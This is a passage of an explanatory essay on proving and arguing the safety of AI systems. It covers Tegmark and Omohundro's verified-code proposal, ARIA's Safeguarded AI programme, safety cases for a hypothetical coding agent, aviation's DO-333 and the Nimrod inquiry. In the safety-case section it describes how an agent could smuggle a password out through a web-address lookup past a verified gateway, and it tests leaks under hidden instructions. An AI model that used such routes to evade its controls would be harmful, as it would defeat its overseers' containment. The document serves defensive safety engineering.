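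Tegmark and Omohundro respond that useful work can begin before anyone defines harm. A rule such as "nobody can log in without a valid password" is much easier to state, as are limits on where a chip will operate or when it will stop working. These rules would make some attacks harder, and they would be useful even if the larger plan failed. But they cover only access and hardware, so a chatbot could obey all of them and still give a patient bad advice.

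### What guarantees would cost

In the grid example, the guarantee reduces performance only slightly, because the main controller can be any neural network that passes the check and the backup takes over only when something unusual happens. Performance would fall much more if developers had to replace neural networks with verified code, as Tegmark and Omohundro propose for powerful systems.

They do not expect the replacement to be slower or less capable. They think neural networks are better than ordinary programs at learning, but have no special advantage once someone has found the algorithm they learned. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes an automated method that extracted the algorithm from a network that had learned to add numbers and wrote it as Python code. His team then used Dafny to prove that the algorithm adds any numbers correctly. Tegmark calls this a toy example.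 People already knew a simple algorithm for addition, but no one has found a compact program that does what a large language model does.

Tegmark and Omohundro also concede that an AI may need to reach the level of AGI before it can turn all its own knowledge into code, and that this could be too late. They hope a separate AI could extract the knowledge by examining the network from outside.

If verified systems turn out to be less capable, companies will have a reason not to use them. *Formal Verification is Overrated* supports having AI write verified software, but argues that a plan to build only such software and forgo generally capable AI would be uncompetitive. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that developers could spread much of the cost over time, because once someone has written a good specification and built the tools, checking the next system would be cheaper. This is plausible for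 a series of similar grid controllers, but less convincing for frontier models, whose abilities and uses change with each release.

Tegmark wants governments to ban AGI that lacks quantitative safety limits, as they ban the sale of drugs whose makers have not measured the risks. Within a country, a ban would remove the competitive disadvantage of meeting these limits, but developers elsewhere would need similar rules.

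### Undecidability

Some critics argue that computer science rules out safety proofs. Suppose a program called Checker could determine whether any other program will ever contact a forbidden address. For any program *P*, we could write a program *Q* that runs *P* with its network connection disabled and then contacts the address. *Q* contacts the address if and only if *P* finishes, so Checker could determine whether any program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this. Rice's theorem extends his result to every non-trivial property of what programs compute.

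The result means that no method gives the right answer for *every* program, but people can still prove things about a particular program, as seL4's developers did. Omohundro replies on LessWrong that engineers do not have to verify arbitrary software, because they can design systems to be verifiable. For example, if *Q* runs behind the gateway, *Q* cannot reach the forbidden address whether or not *P* finishes, so the seller does not have to determine whether *P* will finish.

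A checker can return "proved", "disproved" or "don't know", and a careful company can refuse to run anything in the last group, though it will then lose the use of some safe programs. A neural network produces each output in a fixed number of steps, so a verifier could always find the answer in principle. Verification is hard because this might take longer than anyone can wait, not because the problem is undecidable.

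*On Controllability of AI* goes too far in claiming that even if someone could build a safe system, no one could prove it safe. Its case is stronger for adaptive systems in unknown environments, but the difficulty there is the lack of a world model. A critic on LessWrong gives the good example of a program whose series of ordinary requests happens to trigger an undiscovered bug in someone else's database server. To prove that this will never happen, the programmer would need the code of every server the program might contact, so designing a system to be provable helps only with the parts the designer controls.

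Omohundro clarified in the same discussion that he is mainly trying to protect infrastructure from attacks by AI. Another commenter thought this was a useful supplement to other safety work, but pointed out that a hostile AGI could build its own equipment somewhere hidden. Omohundro agreed that this could be a huge problem and said he did not yet understand it well.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

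The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple designed it and was its first director. ARIA originally aimed to build what it called a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use world models and proofs to understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents. One technical area would produce the languages and proof-checking tools, another would train AI to use them, and a third would apply the results in fields such as energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications.

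| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| Early 2024 | ARIA publishes the original plan, and work begins in the middle of the year |
| June 2025 | ARIA invites bids for a single £18 million machine-learning team |
| November 2025 | ARIA announces that it has cancelled the competition and will concentrate on the tools |
| By May 2026 | ARIA drops its second call for applications in physical systems and turns to cybersecurity; Ammann becomes director, and Dalrymple becomes technical adviser |
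| May 2026 | Ammann publishes a new plan with two technical areas, tools and applications |
| End of 2027 | The programme is due to finish |

Dalrymple explains the cancellation in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Frontier models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon acquire many of the skills the £18 million team was meant to develop. He also thought it more likely than not that ARIA would have rejected every bid. The money went to the tools, which are intended to let many AI agents write models, specifications and proofs together while people check the assumptions.

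This decision looks sound given the Lean proofs that AI companies published in 2026. But better theorem provers do not supply the biological knowledge or the definition of harm that Dickson and others found missing. Ammann recognises part of this problem in her plan. As proofs become easier to produce, she expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which one strand of the programme aims to help people examine. ARIA had also funded six teams to study how specifications could reflect society's values.

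The programme's purpose has also changed. The original plan was partly meant to build consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind gatekeepers. Ammann now considers timely international agreement on this less likely, and ARIA says events have disproved its hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. The programme therefore now aims to make society more resilient to AI. One proposed demonstration is a formally verified firewall for connections between power stations, water systems and other infrastructure. The firewall could stop an AI system from breaking into a power station, but it would not make the AI system itself safe.

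ARIA has published few results so far on the safety of working systems. One team, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the process and identified promising uses for AI. Neither ARIA's programme page nor the new plan gives a measured failure rate or a proven risk limit for a system in use. A funding call that closed in July 2026 invited some teams to build and verify security-critical software and others to attack it. The attackers may be especially useful because they can look for weaknesses that the proofs don't cover.

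Ammann cites HACMS, an earlier American military research programme, as evidence that verification works in the field. Its engineers installed verified components, including seL4, on real vehicles such as a manned helicopter, and the components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers. This is a strong result about software security, but it did not show that the helicopter would fly safely, and the programme did not involve a general-purpose AI model.

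Nobody has yet produced a comparable result for a general-purpose model, and ARIA no longer plans to build the gatekeeper that was supposed to provide one. Ammann still lists physical systems such as power grids as later applications. The existing projects on these systems will run to completion, but ARIA cancelled the call that would have funded the next stage.

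## Combining review, standards and proof in one safety argument

Nobody has proved a limit on the risk from a general-purpose AI model, so a company that sells a product containing one needs other evidence as well. The seller of the coding agent could prove what the software around the model does, test the agent by a standard method, have an auditor check the company's practices, and ask outside experts whether the evidence is enough. A safety case can connect these pieces of evidence, but each connection depends on assumptions that somebody has to check.

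### A safety case for the coding agent

The seller originally claimed that the agent cannot send data outside an approved network and that deploying it carries a low risk of severe harm. A checkable version might be: "In a year of use at one customer, version 3 of the agent, installed with the standard settings, has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a loss of more than $10 million." All figures in this example are invented.

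| Part of the claim | Method | Evidence | Main assumption | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent cannot contact an unapproved address | Proof | A machine-checked proof about the gateway | All data leaves through the gateway | An installer leaves another connection open |
| The agent rarely reveals secrets to approved addresses | Tests run by a standard method | At most four leaks in 1,000 tasks with hidden instructions | Real attacks resemble the test, and the agent behaves the same outside it | Attackers invent a new trick |
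| The company installs the right version, maintains the list of addresses and reads the logs | Audit against a management standard | Records of past installations, and interviews | Staff work the same way between audits | Staff stop reading the logs |
| The case covers every serious danger, and the remaining risk is acceptable | External review | The reviewers' objections and the seller's answers | The reviewers have the right expertise and have seen everything relevant | Nobody thinks of a danger |

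The proof covers every message that reaches the gateway, and a verified kernel such as seL4 can stop the agent from tampering with the gateway. But data could leave by another route. For example, when a computer looks up a web address, it may send the name to an outside server, and the agent could hide a password in that name. The seller should also hire testers to try to get data out of a complete installation.

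The tests give a 95% upper bound of about 0.9% on the leak rate. If a customer faces 100 such attacks a year, the agent could leak about one password a year. The seller can then meet its limit on severe losses only if fewer than about 1 in 9,000 leaks cause one. More tests of the agent cannot show this, because the loss depends on what the password opens. The seller might argue that the agent receives only passwords that expire within an hour and open nothing important.

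That argument depends on the staff who set up each installation, so the auditor has to check their work. If the auditor inspects 150 randomly chosen installations and finds no mistakes, the error rate could still be as high as 2%, by the rule of three. The seller could do better by using a small verified program to issue the passwords. The seller would then have a proof that every password expires on time, without relying on each installer to set the limit.

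The external reviewers look for gaps between these pieces, perhaps using a method such as Assurance 2.0. Feakins and colleagues found one in a published framework for AI safety cases. The framework attached evidence directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, without arguing why the evidence was enough. The reviewers of the coding agent would notice a similar gap if the seller cited its leak tests but never explained what someone could access with a leaked password.

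The reviewers also judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, but someone at the company must take responsibility for it. In British safety practice, as Feakins and colleagues explain, a "risk owner" decides whether to accept a risk or spend more on reducing it. The owner may stop when the cost of a further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. A risk owner at the seller would have an interest in finding the next fix too expensive, and the customers would suffer most of the loss. The reviewers should therefore see the cost estimates, and the customers should see the final figure.

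### How doubt about the assumptions limits the whole case

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a report which puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion gives that chance only on the condition that its argument is sound. If *X* is the harm and *A* means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | ¬*A*) P(¬*A*).

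The last part is the chance that the argument fails, P(¬*A*), multiplied by the chance of harm if it does. For the gateway, *A* means that the assumptions of the proof hold. Suppose that the risk of a severe loss is then one in a million per year. Suppose also that there is a 2% chance that an assumption is false, and that the loss would then have a 5% chance. The total is

0.000001 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.02 ≈ 0.001,

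or about 1 in 1,000. The figures are illustrative, but they show which numbers matter. The total is about a thousand times the risk under the proof's assumptions and ten times the seller's limit. A better proof would not help, since reducing the one in a million to one in a billion would leave the total at about 1 in 1,000.

A 2% doubt is reasonable. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They regard this as a lower limit on the rate of serious flaws, because many flawed papers are never retracted. A machine-checked proof is much more reliable than a typical paper, but the machine does not check whether an installer has left a connection open.

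Ord and colleagues divide the ways an argument can fail into theory, model and calculation. For the gateway, the theory includes how the hardware behaves, the model includes the routes by which data can leave, and the calculation is the proof itself. If the chance of a fault is 0.5% in the theory, 1.5% in the model and 0.01% in the calculation, the chance that all three are sound is 0.995 × 0.985 × 0.9999, or 98%, which leaves the same 2% doubt. The seller would gain much more from another search for routes out of the computer than from a second proof checker, which would barely reduce the doubt.

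When an argument puts a risk at one in a million, doubt about the argument raises the total estimated risk, because nearly any other estimate would be higher. Ord and colleagues acknowledge that with ordinary probabilities, doubt can lower the estimate as easily as raise it.

They also argue that the doubt can be reduced, even though every argument might be flawed. A second argument does this if it does not depend on the same assumptions. Suppose the customer has its own firewall, which would prevent 95% of the losses that occur when the gateway's assumptions fail. The chance of a loss when they fail would drop from 5% to 0.25%, and the total risk to about 1 in 20,000. To get the same result by checking assumptions alone, the seller would have to reduce its doubt about them from 2% to about 0.1%. But if the same installer set up both barriers from the same faulty network plan, the firewall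 might add no protection.

### What aviation accepts as proof

Aviation regulators already accept safety arguments that combine a standard, proofs, tests and reviews. Developers of software for commercial aircraft follow DO-178C, which sets objectives for every stage from the requirements to the finished program. The previous version relied on testing, so Airbus needed a special arrangement with the authorities to use proofs instead. A 2011 supplement, DO-333, lets developers replace some tests with proofs, as Moy and Ledinot (2013) explain in *Testing or Formal Verification*.

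*Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context* (Brown, Delseny and colleagues, 2010) described the planned conditions while the supplement was still a draft. The notation must have a precise mathematical meaning. The method must be sound, meaning it never reports a property as true when it might be false. The developer must justify every assumption, and someone must check that the formal statement is at least as strict as the requirement in ordinary language. If the proof is about the source code, the developer must also show that the property still holds in the compiled code that the aircraft's computer runs. Even then, testing the compiled code remains mandatory.

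Aircraft software testers also measure which parts of the program their tests have run. This can reveal a missing test, a missing requirement or code that should not be there. A proof does not run the program, so DO-333 replaces this measurement with four other checks. The right-hand column shows how they apply to the gateway.

| Check | What the developer must show | A question about the gateway |
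|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The proof covers each requirement fully, and its assumptions are justified | Has anyone confirmed that no data can bypass it? |
| Completeness | The requirements specify an output for every possible input | What happens to a message with no address? |
| Data flow | No output depends on an input that it should not depend on | Can the text of a message change the approved list? |
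| Extraneous code | Every part of the program serves a requirement | Did a programmer leave in a test command that skips the address check? |

People still do much of the checking. Moy and Ledinot note that no formal method can find every missing requirement, and DO-333 calls for a review or another non-formal analysis to find extraneous code. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1037 Formal Methods Objectives for Executable Object Code* (2020) states that a developer who applies proofs to the final code must meet all the usual objectives for that code, plus one more for checking the verification itself.

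Airbus has used proofs in place of some tests on parts of the critical software for the A380 and A350 airliners and the A400M military aircraft. Engineers write a precise requirement for each small function, and a tool tries to prove that the code meets it. They still test how the functions work together, including their timing and their interaction with the hardware. Moy and Ledinot report that this takes less effort overall than testing each function, particularly because it makes maintenance easier. Ledinot worked at the aircraft maker Dassault and a co-author worked at Airbus, so they were partly judging their own companies' methods.

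According to *Formal Methods Tool Qualification*, a NASA project summary, developers under the supplement no longer have to justify proofs as an alternative to the normal method, but they can still have trouble showing that their proof tools are reliable enough. NASA also expected developers to need more guidance, so it commissioned worked examples from Boeing and Rockwell Collins and published them as *DO-333 Case Studies*.

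For neural networks, the nearest equivalent to DO-333 is the international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2. ISO/IEC (2023) describes it as a methodology for selecting, applying and managing formal methods to prove robustness properties. Its stated scope is much narrower than that of DO-333, which also specifies where a proof can replace a test in certifying a whole program.

Suppose the seller adds a small neural network that scans outgoing messages for passwords. The seller might use formal methods to prove that the network is robust, meaning that slight changes to a message's numerical representation never change the network's answer. This wouldn't prove that the answer is correct, because a robust network could miss a password and still miss it after every slight change. The seller would still need to test how many real passwords the network catches, and a reviewer would have to judge whether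 the proof covered a wide enough range of changes to matter. Even the robustness proof isn't feasible for the model inside the agent.

### How several checks can fail together

The engineers, testers, auditor and reviewers may all work from the same list of dangers. If the list contains only leaks, they may all overlook the risk that the agent could put a security flaw into software the customer then sells. The agent could do this without making a forbidden connection, the flaw would not count as a leak in the tests, and it could appear even if the staff followed every procedure.

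Suppose three checks each miss 10% of dangers. If their misses are independent, only 1 danger in 1,000 gets past all three. But if all three use the same list of dangers, and 5% of dangers are missing from it, about 1 in 20 gets past. Reviewers can reduce this problem by writing their own list, with help from programmers who use the agent every day, before they read the seller's.

A danger that everyone has identified can also go unchecked if each party assumes that another is checking it. The proof assumes that the list of approved addresses is correct, the testers use the list that the seller gives them, and the auditor confirms that a manager signed each addition. The reviewers see a proof, a test report and a clean audit, but nobody has checked whether one of the approved websites publishes whatever it receives. Bisconti and Galisai warn of the same problem among regulators, where the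 sector authority and the digital technology authority may each assume that the other is responsible for a control.

On 2 September 2006 the Nimrod XV230, a British military reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a hot pipe. The danger came from design decisions up to 37 years old, and a safety case completed the year before the crash should have identified it. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, led an inquiry and published his findings as *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

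Three organisations had worked on the safety case. The executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, sets out what each of them did:

- BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did most of the analysis but left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". The fatal one was among them. At the handover meetings BAE gave the impression that it had finished the work.
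- The Ministry of Defence's project team did not read BAE's reports carefully. It later classified the fire hazard as "tolerable".
- QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the work without having read any of the reports.

The Nimrod's safety case had a manufacturer's analysis, a customer's acceptance and an independent approval, but the acceptance and approval added almost nothing because they relied on the analysis. Many of those involved also assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. METR similarly relied on months of public use when it judged the risks of Claude Opus 4.6. Such evidence is useful, but it does little to rule out a rare danger, and it can make people less careful about the rest of the case.

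The seller could guard against this with a hazard log, which safety engineers use to track dangers. For every assumption, the log would name the person who checked it and the evidence they examined. An assumption is still open if nobody has signed for it, or if two people each name the other as the one who checked it.

### When evidence expires

A sound safety case can become unsound when something changes. The seller does not have to redo all the evidence after each change, because different pieces of evidence depend on different things.

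| Change | Evidence to renew | Evidence that may still hold |
|---|---|---|
| New version of the model | Tests of the agent, and the external review if the model has important new abilities | The gateway proof, which assumes nothing about the model |
| New version of the gateway | The proof | Tests of the agent, if the gateway treats it as before |
| New tool or approved address | Tests and review of what the agent could do with it | The proof, although the rule now permits more |
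| Newly discovered attack | Tests that did not include it, and the proof if the attack breaks an assumption about the hardware | The audit |
| New owner or a large change of staff | The audit | Proofs and tests of the same version |

The seller should decide in advance which changes count as significant, as Bisconti and Galisai propose, and enforce the rule automatically where possible. For example, the gateway could compare a digital fingerprint of the model with that of the tested version, and block the agent's connection if they differ. This would not work if another company runs the model on its own computers, so the seller would need a contract requiring notice of every update.

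Some assumptions fail without anyone noticing, so the case also needs an expiry date. Suppose the doubt about the gateway's assumptions is 2% when they are checked, and there is a 0.5% chance each month that a sound assumption fails. After a year the doubt is 1 − 0.98 × 0.995¹², or 7.7%. With the same 5% chance of a severe loss, the total risk rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 260. To keep the doubt below 4%, the seller has to recheck the assumptions every four months. The monthly figure is a guess, but the seller could improve it by recording how often the checks find a failed assumption.

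Renewal takes much more work with some methods than with others. At Dassault, specialists needed about a person-month to set up an automated analysis of flight-control software. Other engineers could then rerun it, which saved roughly a person-month on each later release. The seller could also rerun the gateway proof and the standard tests after every update. It could not repeat an external review that often if each one took four person-months, as the review of DeepMind's safety case did. The reviewers should therefore specify which changes would require another review.

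Expiry must also have a consequence, because the date makes no difference if an expired claim stays on the website and the agent keeps running as before. Until the seller renews the evidence, it could restrict the agent to the customer's own network.

### Do safety cases produce anything but paperwork?

Combining review, standards and proof produces a lot of documentation, and critics can point to industries where producing documents became the goal. *Normalisation of Deviance*, in the London Review of Books, quotes the Nimrod inquiry's report as saying that the aircraft's safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. The engineers and crews at the Nimrod's base had no part in writing the safety case, and few knew it existed.

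In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) lists a dozen faults he found in military safety cases generally. Consultants who might never have seen the equipment wrote long documents in obscure language, gave minor hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and set out to show that the equipment was safe instead of looking for ways it might be unsafe. For old aircraft, they described the original design and ignored decades of wear. Auditors mostly checked whether people had followed the process.

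A former railway inspector had given similar evidence to Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, saying that auditors tended to follow paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. Audits of AI developers against a management standard could easily repeat this mistake. Diagrams can make the problem worse. Haddon-Cave saw charts of safety arguments that were yards long and warned that their complexity gives false comfort.

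He still calls safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly. The inquiry concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of XV230. This conclusion is counterfactual but plausible, because BAE had already listed the fatal hazard and someone only had to follow it up.

Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter, writing them in-house and giving front-line staff a major role. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases", to remind people that the aim is to manage risk and not to assume safety, but the military still uses the old name. According to *Nimrod Review*, a December 2009 statement (Haddon-Cave, 2009), the government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases. *MASSC*, a manual from Britain's Military Aviation Authority (MAA), has a chapter on common pitfalls that draws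 on the Nimrod case. ONR, the British nuclear regulator, gives its inspectors a guide with an appendix on the same failures. Regulators who know these failures well have kept the method, which suggests that they find it useful but does not show how well it works.

*Moving From SMS to Safety Case* (Zotov, 2021) cites a rare attempt to measure the benefits of safety cases. Det Norske Veritas, a company that provides safety assessments, estimated that the accidents avoided in the North Sea oil industry would have cost more than twice as much as the safety cases. The estimate compares later losses with those expected from past accidents. But governments have generally required safety cases after a major disaster, as Zotov also notes. If the past accidents include that disaster, losses would probably have fallen afterwards even without safety cases. Other improvements made at the same time could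 also explain part of the saving.

Software for commercial aircraft provides some evidence for layered checks under a detailed standard, DO-178. Moy and Ledinot reported that, by 2013, no deaths had been attributed to software that failed to implement its requirements since the previous version of the standard came out in 1992. Projects could spend up to seven times as much on verification as on all other development. However, this record excludes accidents in which the software met its requirements but the requirements were wrong. It also comes from an industry with skilled engineers and strict regulators, so it does not show how much the paperwork contributed.

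Safety engineers themselves consider it an open question how well safety cases work. The paper *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* asks how, in what circumstances and to what extent safety cases meet their intended needs, and which research methods could be used to find out.

The seller of the coding agent could collect some of this evidence itself. It could record every change the safety case led to in the product, such as closing a connection or making passwords expire sooner. If the safety case never led to a change, the product may already have been safe, or nobody may have read the case. To find out which, the seller could leave an unapproved connection open in a test installation, without telling the auditor or the reviewers, and see whether anyone reports it.
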